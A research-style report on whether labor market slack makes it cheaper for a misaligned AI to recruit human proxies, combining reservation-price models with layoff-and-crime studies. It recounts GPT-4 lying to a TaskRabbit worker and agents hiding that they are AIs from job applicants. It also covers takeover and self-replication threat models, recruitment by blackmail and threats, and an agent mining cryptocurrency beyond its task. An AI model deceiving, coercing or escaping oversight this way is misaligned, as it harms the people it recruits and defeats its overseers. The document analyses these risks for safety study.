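# Does unemployment make it cheaper for misaligned AI to recruit people?

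## What labor market slack is and how it could lower the price of recruits

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages or making payments, with little human direction. Most agents have no body, so if a plan requires collecting a package, photographing a building or damaging a machine, the agent has to find a person willing to do it, and will usually have to pay them. This is most worrying when the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If many people are out of work or live on gig work (work paid by the task, usually through an online platform, without a lasting employment contract), would a misaligned system find willing people more cheaply, or find more of them?

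In this report, the principal is the person, state or AI system that wants a task done, and a proxy is a person who carries it out while the principal stays hidden. An unwitting proxy does not know the true purpose of the task or who ordered it. For example, a courier who collects a parcel for a stranger may think it is an ordinary delivery. Someone paid to wreck a machine knows he is doing harm, even if he never learns that an AI system hired him.

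### How economists measure slack

Labor market slack is the gap between the amount of work people want and the amount available, as described by Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions. The best-known indicator of slack is the unemployment rate, which uses a narrow definition of unemployment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, which explains the household survey behind the US figures, people are unemployed if they did no paid work in the survey week, were available for work, and actively looked for a job in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled also count. Anyone who did even one hour of paid work that week is counted as employed, and reading job advertisements without answering any does not count as actively looking.

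People who give up looking for work are therefore not counted in the unemployment rate. The survey classes them as "marginally attached" to the labor force if they want a job, could start one, and searched within the past year but not the past four weeks. The unemployment rate can fall while hiring weakens. This happened in November 2026, when the rate fell to 4.0% because people left the labor force, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026).

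The rate also leaves out involuntary part-timers, who work some hours but want a full-time job and cannot find one. Their number fell 8% in the same month, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026). The broadest official US measure, U-6, adds both groups:

U-6 = (unemployed + marginally attached + involuntary part-time) ÷ (labor force + marginally attached) × 100

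Eurostat uses a similar total. Its *Labour market slack* (2025) puts slack in 2024 at 11.7% of the "extended labour force", or 26.7 million people. The unemployed made up 5.7 of those percentage points, people available for work but not looking 2.7, part-timers who wanted more hours 2.4, and people looking but not yet available 0.9. The mix varies widely by country. Unemployment accounted for three quarters of slack in Slovakia but less than a third in the Netherlands, where underemployed part-timers were the largest group.

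Measures of labor market slack capture gig workers poorly. A driver who gets two short jobs through an app in the survey week counts as employed, and U-6 includes her only if she tells the interviewer that she wants full-time work and cannot get it. A driver who works 45 poorly paid hours appears in no measure of slack, though she might leave for almost any steady job.

Official figures can also overstate slack. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Informal Work and Official Employment Statistics* used eight waves of a survey of informal work, from 2015 to 2022, and found that the official survey wrongly classed some gig workers as jobless or outside the labor force. Correcting this would have raised the share of the population in work by 0.25 to 1.1 percentage points on conservative assumptions, and by as much as 5.1 points on generous ones. The misclassified people tended to be older,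 often called themselves retired, and were more likely than other gig workers to describe the work as a hobby. The paper still concludes that much gig work represents slack. But not everyone who does odd jobs is desperate, and the official figures may overstate how short of work some part-timers are. Another Boston Fed paper, *Who Counts as Employed?*, notes that estimates of slack might not account for the informal work some people do in their spare time.

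Even an accurate count of people in slack is only a rough guide to how cheaply someone could hire them, because the pay each would accept depends on what they would otherwise be doing.

### The reservation price

A person's outside option is the best thing they could do instead of accepting an offer, usually a lawful job or benefits. Their reservation price is the lowest payment for which they would accept a given task. For a task that carries some risk of punishment, a simple version is

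p = w·t + q·C + m

where p is the reservation price, w the hourly value of the outside option, t the hours the task takes, q the chance of being caught as the person sees it, C the loss if caught, and m the person's moral reluctance, expressed in money.

The reasoning goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which analyzed crime as an ordinary economic choice. In Becker's account, people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. In his model, the number of offenses depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all variable that includes lawful income and the "willingness to commit an illegal act". He noted that a rise in lawful income would reduce the incentive to offend. Applied to unemployment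 and civil war, this reasoning became the opportunity-cost theory, the view that people turn to crime or rebellion more readily when lawful work pays them less.

The formula follows from Becker's in a few steps. He wrote the expected utility of an offense, in the letters used here, as

q·U(Y − C) + (1 − q)·U(Y)

where U is the person's utility function and Y is the income from the offense, "monetary plus psychic". For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to Y − q·C. The psychic part of Y is where moral reluctance comes in: if the task pays p and the person finds it distasteful to the extent of m, then Y = p − m. The person accepts when p − m − q·C is at least w·t, the value of the same hours spent on the outside option. Moving terms across gives the reservation price.

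People who dislike risk will ask for more than the formula implies, and people who enjoy it will ask for less. Becker thought offenders tended to enjoy risk, because estimates at the time showed that crime responded more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the sentence.

If a proxy believes the errand is harmless, q·C and m both drop to about zero, so p is about w·t, the going rate for an hour or two of work. Deception can therefore remove the parts of the price that unemployment has little effect on.

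### Why slack lowers the price twice

Labor market slack directly lowers w, the value of a person's next-best use of an hour. Someone who loses a job, or gets fewer orders through an app, gives up less by working for a recruiter, so the recruiter can pay less for that hour. Unemployment benefits make this drop smaller.

Slack also makes punishment less costly. Becker pointed out that a prison term costs the offender the earnings he forgoes inside, as well as his freedom, so that a sentence of given length generally costs more to people who could earn more outside. The same holds for a criminal record, which does little further damage to the prospects of someone whom employers already turn away. To see how much this matters, split C into two parts: w·T, where T is the number of working hours a conviction would cost, and A, which covers everything else, such as fines, shame and lost liberty.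 The price becomes

p = w·(t + q·T) + q·A + m

A one-dollar fall in w now lowers the price by t + q·T dollars. For short errands, the expected loss of earnings can easily exceed the pay for the time spent, because a 1% chance of losing a year's work is equivalent to about twenty hours of pay.

Strictly, the w that multiplies T is the wage a person expects in future, and the w that multiplies t is what an hour of their time is worth today. A short layoff lowers the value of a worker's time this month but leaves them with a career to lose, while a worker whose whole occupation has disappeared may have little prospect of either well-paid work now or a career later. Lasting displacement should therefore lower reservation prices more than a recession that puts the same number of people out of work for a few months.

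In this model, slack lowers the price by at most the same proportion as it lowers w, and usually by less, because q·A and m do not change. If wages halve, the price of a task that people regard as ordinary work also roughly halves, but the price of arson may hardly change, because most of that price reflects reluctance and fear of prison.

The weakest assumption here is that m stays fixed. The term measures a person's scruples in dollars, and a dollar is worth more to someone who is behind on the rent. Two people with the same objection to a task may therefore ask for very different sums to overcome it, and hardship could lower m along with w. Losing a job might also leave someone angry enough to care less about the harm. But most people who are short of money do not start taking money for crimes, and we cannot determine from theory alone how much m would change.

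### Cheaper recruits and more recruits

People differ in their outside options, their fear of arrest and, above all, their scruples, so their reservation prices vary widely, and many people would not accept any sum. F(b) is the share of people whose reservation price is at or below an offer b. If slack lowers everyone's reservation price, a principal can hire the same number of people with a smaller offer or hire more people with the same offer.

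How many more people would accept depends on how many had reservation prices just above the old offer. Economists summarize this as labor supply elasticity, the percentage change in work offered when pay changes by one percent. Cutting everybody's reservation price by the same small percentage adds about as many people as raising pay by that percentage. A modest amount of slack could therefore enlarge the pool a good deal if elasticity is high, but even a deep slump would add few people if it is low.

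For a single act, a principal needs only one suitable person, and even in a tight labor market some people would do it for little money. A principal with money gains little from saving part of a small fee. The size of the pool of potential recruits matters more if the plan calls for hundreds of people, or for someone with a rare skill in a particular town.

The share of people willing to accept an offer, F(b), also affects secrecy. A principal that approaches people at random has to ask 1/F(b) of them, on average, before one accepts, and anybody who refuses may go to the police. If the willing share doubles, the expected number of approaches halves. A principal that fears discovery more than cost may gain more from making fewer approaches than from paying less, although this reasoning would not apply in the same way to a misaligned AI that posts one offer for thousands to read.

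### Who has tied unemployment to AI risk

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) argues that the two risks have a common cause. If people build agents that are more capable than humans and have their own goals, humans will be less able to obtain resources and influence. In the extreme case the agents would kill everyone, but they could also win in more familiar ways, by earning the salaries, owning the investments, forming the alliances and doing the persuading. Grace grants that job loss alone would be a vast upheaval and probably would not lead to extinction, but she finds it implausible that humans could be unemployable and still compete successfully in politics. She treats unemployment as a symptom of humans being outcompeted and does not discuss anyone hiring the unemployed. Her argument does imply, however, that if AI systems take over paid work and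 keep some of the proceeds, there would be more money to pay recruits as well as more people who need it.

A more relevant argument, from online forums on AI safety, is that unemployment itself makes a dangerous AI harder to stop. On this view, prolonged mass joblessness would destabilize politics, weaken the public institutions that respond to emergencies, and shrink the budget for safety research, so an attempted AI takeover would go worse for humanity in a depression than in a healthy economy. However, unemployment helps the AI here by weakening the state, and the argument doesn't involve anyone taking money from the AI.

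Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, which gives people leverage. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even totalitarian ones need people to staff their security apparatus. As AI replaces that labor, these institutions lose much of the pressure to keep people fed, represented and free. This can happen without any AI planning a takeover.

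This is nearly the reverse of the recruitment claim. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which the powerful no longer need human labor, while recruitment is a danger only as long as a misaligned AI still needs it. In both cases, the ability to refuse protects people, and losing paid work weakens that protection. Refusing has no effect in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe because nobody asks for people's help, whereas people an AI tries to recruit are less able to afford to say no.

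### The links in the claim

The claim that slack helps a misaligned AI recruit people depends on five linked assumptions, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. **Slack rises.** AI may displace workers without leaving them idle, at least for a while. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow in the early period of automation and collapse only as full automation approaches. On that path, outside options would improve before they got worse.
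2. **Reservation prices fall.** They may not fall by much if benefits replace lost wages, if people expect to be back at work soon, or if fear and reluctance make up most of the price.
3. **More people accept harmful tasks.** A lower price adds a recruit only when it drops below what somebody is offering. The people who lose their jobs may also be people who would refuse at any realistic sum.
4. **A misaligned AI can reach and pay them.** It needs money, a way to send it, and a channel to strangers that platforms, banks and police do not close. Unemployment provides none of these.
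5. **The recruits change what the AI can achieve.** If one willing person was already easy to find, or if the real obstacle is skill or secrecy, a larger pool of untrained job-seekers may add very little.

The AI progress that increases slack would also eventually make human recruits less useful. An AI that can do office work but not physical tasks would put people out of work while still needing them for errands. Once AI systems control capable robots, they would put even more people out of work and have less reason to hire any of them. The claim is therefore most plausible for the period after AI can do office work but before it controls capable robots, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

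## AI systems that have used people, and the threat models built on this

The first well-known case of an AI system using a hired person was a safety test. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became the separate organization METR. ARC wanted to know whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the testers put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, given a small amount of money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money and set up further copies.

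One of the tasks was to get people to do simple jobs through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs. The model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

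The testers chose the goal and supplied the money, though people often retell this as the story of an AI that came up with the idea of hiring a human to get past an obstacle. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, by the blogger thinkingaides, describes a six-page file in which ARC documented the test. ARC gave GPT-4 the details of a debit card with a balance of $250. GPT-4's only task at the start was to get a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service, and send back the login. In OpenAI's account, the model came up with the false excuse itself.

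ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the final version. GPT-4 is now long out of date, so its failure at these tasks is weak evidence about current agents.

When the worker asked the question, they might have refused the job or asked for more money. The false excuse made the job look ordinary again, so the price stayed close to w·t, the going rate for a few minutes of work. Lying cost nothing, whereas the other way to overcome the worker's doubts might have been to offer higher pay.

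### AI managers with human staff

By 2026 AI agents were hiring people for regular jobs. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests agents by letting them run small businesses. It began with vending machines, and by August 2025 it had seven of them, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

Andon Labs then signed a three-year lease on a shop and handed the premises to an AI agent called Luna, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. In April 2026 the company gave Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000, and told it to design and open the store, choose the merchandise and hire the workers, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally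 employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. A human company had therefore approved the budget and guaranteed the wages.

Some applicants may not have known that an AI was interviewing them. RetailWire reported that Luna held video interviews of five to fifteen minutes and offered jobs to about half of the applicants, but did not tell them it was an AI unless they asked. Its stated reason was that putting this in the job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna might have been wrong about this, since some people would take such a job out of curiosity.

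In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs said this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy, then forgotten it, and acted only after the company reminded it. Pandey (2026) reported in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. The store also lost a significant amount of money, if the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) is right.

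Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that April, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona obtained the permits, designed the menu and found suppliers. Euronews (2026) reported that Mona also advertised for baristas on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. An Andon Labs employee told Euronews that the company wanted to see what ethical questions come up when an AI employs people, before this becomes a normal part of the job market.

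The baristas certainly knew that their manager, Mona, was an AI once they had started work. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. The staff displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". By early May the café had made a little over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

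Both agents found applicants who accepted jobs, and recruiting was one of the easier parts of their work. They had more trouble remembering rules, ordering sensibly and making a profit. This suggests that an AI does not need a slump to find people for lawful work, at least in a large city with a real company paying the wages. It is much weaker evidence about harmful work, or about an AI with no company behind it. A misaligned agent acting alone could not offer an employment contract that a court would enforce, so it would probably have to find a person to act as the employer or pay by the task, perhaps through a marketplace such as RentAHuman, where AI agents hire people directly.

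### Karnofsky's human allies

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives one explanation of how software without a body could threaten people. Karnofsky assumes an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely could do. He estimates that whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He then asks what would happen if these copies worked together to overthrow humanity.

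The copies would be vulnerable because people could switch off their servers. They would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers, do research and build equipment without interference. Human allies could provide this by renting servers and buying property in their own names. Because the headquarters would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it hard to notice the danger.

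Karnofsky lists several ways AIs could recruit human allies: manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and sincere promises to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. The AIs could also give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making a lot of money. Wages for people who need work play little part in these methods. An ally who is to rent a server farm needs good credit and a plausible business, and Karnofsky also imagines AIs threatening political leaders and the heads of AI companies. Unemployment does little to make such people available. And if the AIs can make an ally rich, it matters little to them whether the ally would have accepted a fifth less pay.

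Unemployment would matter more at a later stage. Karnofsky imagines the AIs working with humans, some of them unwitting, to manufacture large numbers of robots that the AIs could later take over. This would take workers, many of whom might believe they had ordinary factory jobs. High unemployment would make these workers cheaper and easier to find, as it does for any employer. By then, though, the AIs would already have money, property and allies, so cheaper labor would probably speed them up but not determine whether they succeed.

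In the same post, Karnofsky mentions mass unemployment as a separate and lesser worry. He thinks unrest from job losses is a real concern, but also that civilization has come through very large upheavals before. He does not suggest that unemployment might help the AIs recruit people.

He acknowledges that the whole scenario is speculative, and it assumes that AIs with humanlike abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity. If he is right, a very ambitious plan could begin with a few well-placed people.

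### Agents that copy themselves and pay their own way

A smaller-scale threat is an agent that escapes its developer's control, copies itself onto other computers and earns enough to keep the copies running. ARC tested GPT-4 for this ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later built RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks the ability into parts. The agent has to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install itself on new machines, keep running there, and acquire money or computing power.

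Most of this happens online. People become useful where a business wants to deal with someone who has a name, an address or an institution. OpenAI found an example while testing GPT-4 for other risks. A tester looking for ways to misuse the model connected it to tools for finding and buying chemicals. When the tester tried to order one, the supplier required the address of a university or laboratory, so the order depended on a person with a university affiliation.

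A replicating agent might need very few people of this kind, perhaps one at a time. But they would have to be reliable, because someone who holds an account for the agent can empty or close it, and the agent cannot sue. The agent would also have trouble proving that it will pay, so people might ask for money in advance or for more than the usual rate. An unemployed person may be cheaper to hire, but there is no obvious reason they would be more trustworthy, and someone in financial trouble has a stronger motive to keep the money.

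### Krook's criminal mastermind

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) presents the threat model closest to the recruitment claim. Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues that AI agents can already commit physical crimes by hiring people, whom he calls taskers, through freelance platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. An agent can have taskers drive, move objects, meet people and report what they sense, such as whether food smells bad. To hire them, the agent needs a user to give it credit card details or a login.

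Krook's introduction sets out three scenarios. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent breaks the law to achieve it. For example, a user asks an agent to make lots of money, the agent hires freelancers to set up a company and organize meetings, and within weeks the user is shocked to find that it has built a pyramid scheme. In the second, nobody can identify the user, so investigators cannot tell whether the agent followed instructions. In the third, a user sets a team of agents to work on a crime, and they hire taskers in separate branches, like the cells of a terrorist group, so that a tasker may never see the whole plan. The body of the paper adds two more scenarios, one with a single user who deliberately plans a crime and one with a group of users who share control of an agent.

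The taskers' criminal liability depends on the innocent agent principle. In English criminal law, an innocent agent is someone who carries out the physical act of a crime without knowing what they are part of. The law treats the person behind them as the perpetrator. Krook cites the old case of *Saunders and Archer*, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder and did not convict the wife.

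A person is guilty of helping with an offense only if they know at least the essential facts that make it an offense. Deliberately avoiding questions may not be a defense, because courts can treat willful ignorance as a guilty state of mind. In each of Krook's five scenarios, the tasker's liability depends on what the tasker knew.

Krook is mainly concerned with the resulting gap in responsibility. A court cannot convict the AI, the developer may not have foreseen the crime, and the user may not have wanted it. He considers four parties (user, AI agent, developer and tasker) in five scenarios, which gives twenty outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one outcome and escapes liability in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence. Because the cases are imagined, these counts don't measure how often real offenders would go free, but they do show how much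 of the law depends on knowledge that an AI could keep from the people it hires.

Keeping people ignorant of a task's purpose also makes them cheaper to hire, since a tasker who thinks an errand is harmless charges only for time. Labor market slack affects that whole price, but the sums are tiny. If an errand normally costs $30 and slack cuts that by a fifth, the agent saves $6. Slack therefore has its largest percentage effect on the tasks where money is least likely to be an obstacle.

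Financial need could also make people look less closely at a job. A tasker who is behind on the rent may prefer not to know the purpose of a strange request that someone with plenty of other offers could question or turn down. If so, slack would enlarge the pool of unwitting proxies by more than the fall in wages implies. This is psychologically plausible, but Krook makes a legal argument and offers no evidence on it.

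Some acts, such as setting fire to a warehouse, can't be disguised as errands, so an AI agent that wanted one done would have to find someone willing to do it knowingly. Russia's intelligence services do this in Europe when they hire "disposable agents", untrained people recruited online for small acts of sabotage or spying. The pay for such tasks has to make up for the recruit's fear and reluctance, unlike the pay for a task that seems harmless.

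Krook proposes holding users and taskers strictly liable, without proof of intent or negligence, where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge. He also thinks courts may come to expect taskers to take reasonable care, for instance before accepting a huge transfer of money from an agent. Either change would add some of q·C back to the price of an innocent-looking errand. People would charge more or avoid clients they could not identify, which would leave fewer people for a misaligned AI to recruit. But honest gig workers would bear the same risk with little means of checking a client, and those who most needed the money would be the least likely to turn work down.

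### Where the money would come from

The simplest source of money is the user, since an agent with a company card doesn't have to earn anything. Luna's $100,000 would pay for more than 3,300 errands at $30 each, and Krook's plots involve only a few. If the price fell by a fifth, the same budget would cover more than 4,100 errands, which would make no difference to a plan that needed ten. The owner might notice the charges on the card statement, and that is a much bigger obstacle than the price.

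An agent without an owner would have to earn money or steal it. Karnofsky expects AIs to make money from research and from trading in financial markets. Krook points to agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, and describes an agent that started mining cryptocurrency while Alibaba was training it, though its task did not require this. The Andon Labs businesses are less impressive, since the $14,000 from the vending machines was sales before costs and the café was using up its budget. However, it is hard for anyone to make money from a café, and an agent that sold software or did remote work would not have to pay for rent or café staff.

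Labor market slack makes the most difference to an AI agent with very little money. The $250 on ARC's debit card would pay for eight errands at $30 each, or ten if slack lowered the price to $24. Two extra errands might matter to an agent that was trying to get started, but the discount would soon stop mattering once the agent had a steady income.

### Help without pay

An AI that can persuade people may not have to pay them. Krook's example is Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness who talked at length to Sarai, a companion he had created on the AI app Replika. On December 5, 2021 he told it that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he said he planned to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise", and when he doubted that he could get in, it told him that he could. He later scaled a wall with a grappling hook, carrying a crossbow, and was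 arrested. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he committed the crime. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts require very little encouragement for this.

Chail was already intent on an assassination, and Sarai, which had no plan of its own, agreed with what he told it. The case is evidence that a chatbot's approval can strengthen someone's resolve, which is much easier than picking out a stranger and talking them into a crime. Approval may have lowered m, the moral reluctance term in his reservation price. Because he was willing to act for nothing, cheaper labor is irrelevant to someone like him. Unemployment might still play a part, separately from wages, if it left people lonely and with long hours to talk to a chatbot.

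Threats can also replace pay. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair, and a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer believed that it was trying to shame him into accepting it. If refusing would cost a person L, the price becomes

p = w·t + q·C + m − L

and a large enough L brings it down to zero. Here slack could help the AI in a way that has nothing to do with hiring the unemployed. A threat to expose something that would get a person fired is more frightening when new jobs are scarce, so a weak labor market could make people who still have jobs easier to coerce.

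## Laid-off workers in Brazil, Colombia and the United States: does job loss lead to crime?

The best evidence on whether job loss makes people more willing to break the law comes from studies of mass layoffs, in which a firm dismisses a large part of its workforce at once, usually because the firm is in trouble. The workers' own conduct has little to do with the dismissals, so researchers can compare their later crimes with those of similar workers who kept their jobs. Comparing employed people with unemployed people in general would be misleading, because someone who drinks heavily or steals at work is more likely both to lose a job and to commit a crime, and an arrest can itself lead to someone losing their job.

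The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in crime rate among laid-off workers) − (change in crime rate among similar workers who kept their jobs)

Comparing changes in crime rates removes any lasting difference between the two groups. Subtracting the change among workers who weren't laid off removes trends that affect everybody, such as a police crackdown. The method assumes that both groups' crime rates would have changed in the same way without the layoff. Researchers check this by testing whether the rates moved in parallel beforehand.

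### Brazil's mass layoffs

*The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) linked the records of men in formal jobs (those registered with the state) to criminal cases filed in Brazilian courts from 2009 to 2017. It followed full-time private-sector workers aged 20 to 50 who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2012 and 2014, where a mass layoff meant that a firm with at least 15 workers dismissed a third or more of them within a year. It matched each man with another who had the same age, pay band, time in the job, industry and state, and who worked at a firm of similar size that had no mass layoff.

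In the year before the layoff, 0.52% of the men who lost their jobs were prosecuted. Over the next four years, job loss raised the annual rate by an average of 0.12 percentage points, or 23%. That is 12 more men prosecuted each year for every 10,000 laid off, and more than 99% of the laid-off men had no recorded prosecution in a given year. These figures undercount crime, because many crimes never reach a court and almost half of the court records did not name the defendant. Correcting for the missing names would roughly double both the starting rate and the increase, but would leave the 23% unchanged.

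Economically motivated crimes such as theft, robbery and drug trafficking rose by 43%, with robbery alone up 91%, and violent crimes rose by 17%. But traffic offenses also rose by 12%, and prosecutions for failing to obey an official order by 44%. Neither offense makes money, so Britto and colleagues take the increases as a sign that stress plays a part. The police might have watched unemployed men more closely, which would inflate the figures. However, arrests of people caught in the act, which leave the police less discretion, rose even more, by 134%.

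Britto and colleagues used a machine-learning method to predict the increase for each man, and the predictions ranged from 7% in the least affected tenth to 68% in the most affected tenth. The increase was largest among young men and men who had recently started their jobs, while pay and education made little difference. The average worker had about ten years of schooling, so the study is weak evidence about university graduates in office jobs, who might make up many of the people AI displaces.

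A parent's layoff also raised the prosecution rate among adult sons living with them by 18%, from a baseline of 1.06%, though the sons' own employment did not change. Measures of labor market slack would not capture this effect.

### Medellín and Washington State

*Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia* (Khanna, Medina and colleagues, 2021) is a similar study of Medellín, a city with powerful street gangs. It followed 457,096 men and women in formal jobs, about 28% of whom worked at firms that lost 30% to 90% of their staff in 2010. The study counted only first arrests. In the year before the layoffs, 0.16% of workers were arrested, and the rate rose by 47% in the year of the layoff and 35% in the next. The increase was concentrated among men, although women lost similar amounts of income.

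The Medellín study also has some evidence on whether layoffs raise arrests more when other jobs are scarce. In industries with below-average job growth, the arrest rate rose by 70% in the year of the layoff. In faster-growing industries, the data were consistent with no increase. The opportunity-cost theory predicts this pattern, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

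In the United States, Rose (2018), in *The Effects of Job Loss on Crime*, studied people in Washington State who had already been on probation or in prison. He compared about 2,800 who lost their jobs in roughly 450 layoffs with about 3,400 who stayed on at the same firms. Police arrested 3.6% of the laid-off workers in the quarter before the layoff. Losing their jobs raised their arrest rate by 2.3 percentage points in the quarter of the layoff and by 1.2 points in the next. Over three years, about 25% of the workers who stayed committed a new offense, and the share was about 7 percentage points higher among those laid off. Property crime and domestic violence rose most.

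| Study | Who lost a job | Rate before the layoff | Rise after the layoff | Extra people per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britto and colleagues | Men in formal jobs, Brazil | 0.52% prosecuted in a year | 0.12 points a year | 12 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Men and women in formal jobs, Medellín | 0.16% arrested for the first time in a year | 0.07 points in the first year | 7 |
| Rose | Past offenders, Washington State | 3.6% arrested in a quarter | 2.3 points in the first quarter | 230 |

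The three studies measure crime differently, so the last column is only a rough comparison, but the gap between ordinary workers and past offenders is very large. The percentage increases are much closer together. A similar percentage increase adds far more offenders to a group that already offends often, so the number of people a layoff pushes into crime depends heavily on who loses their job.

Studies in Denmark and Norway also found that layoffs raised crime. Khanna and colleagues calculate the increases as 0.57 percentage points from a base of 1.8% in the Danish study and 0.35 points from a base of 1.75% in the Norwegian one. Votruba, one of the researchers on the Norwegian study, expected job loss to do more damage in the United States because its safety net is weaker, according to Case Western Reserve University. Rose's larger numbers don't confirm this, because everyone he studied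 had a criminal history.

### Benefits, credit and the need for cash

If a shortage of money drives these crimes, unemployment benefits should reduce them. Brazil pays laid-off workers about 80% of their old salary for up to five months, but a worker can claim again only if he is laid off at least 16 months after the layoff that led to his last claim. Britto and colleagues compared men laid off just after the 16-month mark with men laid off just before it. In the first six months after losing their jobs, the eligible men were 21% less likely to be prosecuted, a fall of 0.08 percentage points from 0.37%, which was enough to cancel the effect of job loss.

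The estimate is uncertain, because a gap this large would appear about 8% of the time even if benefits had no effect. But the timing supports it, since the gap disappeared when the payments stopped and, in a separate comparison, arrests of people caught in the act rose by 36% just after benefits ran out.

The result also suggests that free time is not the main cause of crime after job loss. Men with benefits worked less and stayed unemployed for longer, so they should have offended more if it were. Nor can the result be explained by men with benefits having more lawful income to lose through crime, because Brazilian workers keep their benefits if they are arrested but lose them if they find a new formal job. Britto and colleagues conclude that laid-off workers turn to crime mainly because many have no savings and cannot borrow.

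This suggests that hardship lowers m, the term for moral reluctance in the reservation-price formula, and that the fall in w matters less. If so, the unemployment rate is a poor guide to how many people a recruiter could tempt. The number of people who had run out of money would matter more, and a wave of layoffs might have its largest effect months later, when benefits expire.

Access to credit had a similar effect in Medellín. Among workers without consumer credit, first arrests rose by 63% in the year of the layoff. Borrowers and non-borrowers differ in many ways, so Khanna and colleagues also studied a 2009 reform that allowed some shops and finance companies to become banks. People who lived near the new branches received more credit, and layoffs then increased their arrests by less, or perhaps not at all.

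Rose found that benefits also reduced crime in Washington. The state pays a fixed share of past earnings up to a maximum, so he could compare how reoffending changed with earnings below and above the point where benefits stop rising. His estimates imply that a 10% rise in benefits leads to about 5% fewer people being charged with a new offense within three quarters. The effect was smaller and much less certain when he fitted curves to the data instead of straight lines. Rose thinks the finding supports Becker's theory, because someone caught committing a crime could lose the benefits. That explanation doesn't work for Brazil, but a shortage of cash could explain both results.

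Denmark is an exception. Britto and colleagues report that the Danish study found no effect of benefits on crime, at least when recipients did not have to train or look for work. Danish workers are richer and may have more savings, so fewer of them might be unable to pay their bills after losing a benefit.

### Why crime fell in the 2008–09 recession

Older studies compared whole areas and, according to Britto and colleagues, generally found more crime where unemployment rose (for example, Raphael and Winter-Ebmer, 2001; Gould, Weinberg and Mustard, 2002). They used national shocks that hit some places harder than others because of their mix of industries. A slump in steel, for example, costs steel towns jobs for reasons unrelated to local crime. But a local slump can also change police budgets, close shops and drive people away, so it is hard to isolate the effect of losing a job. Estimates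 also vary widely. Bennett and Ouazad, who carried out the Danish study, cite Levitt's view that the economy cannot explain how US crime rates changed during the 1990s.

National trends in the United States and Brazil show little about the effect of job loss on crime, because so much else changed in both countries. US unemployment rose sharply in the recession of 2008 and 2009, yet Rose notes that the fall in crime that began in the 1990s sped up, which seems to contradict the area studies. In Brazil, by contrast, the share of men in work fell from 78% to 66% between 1991 and 2017, and the homicide rate rose from 18.5 to 30 per 100,000 people.

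Much of the gap between the layoff studies and the US figures arises because most people who are arrested don't have formal jobs to lose. In Rose's data, 80% of those arrested had no recorded earnings in the quarter of their arrest. Suppose an extra 5% of workers lose their jobs in a recession, and each of them becomes 50% more likely to be arrested. Arrests of workers would then rise by about 2.5%. If workers account for the other fifth of arrests, total arrests would rise by only 0.5%, which even a modest downward trend would hide.

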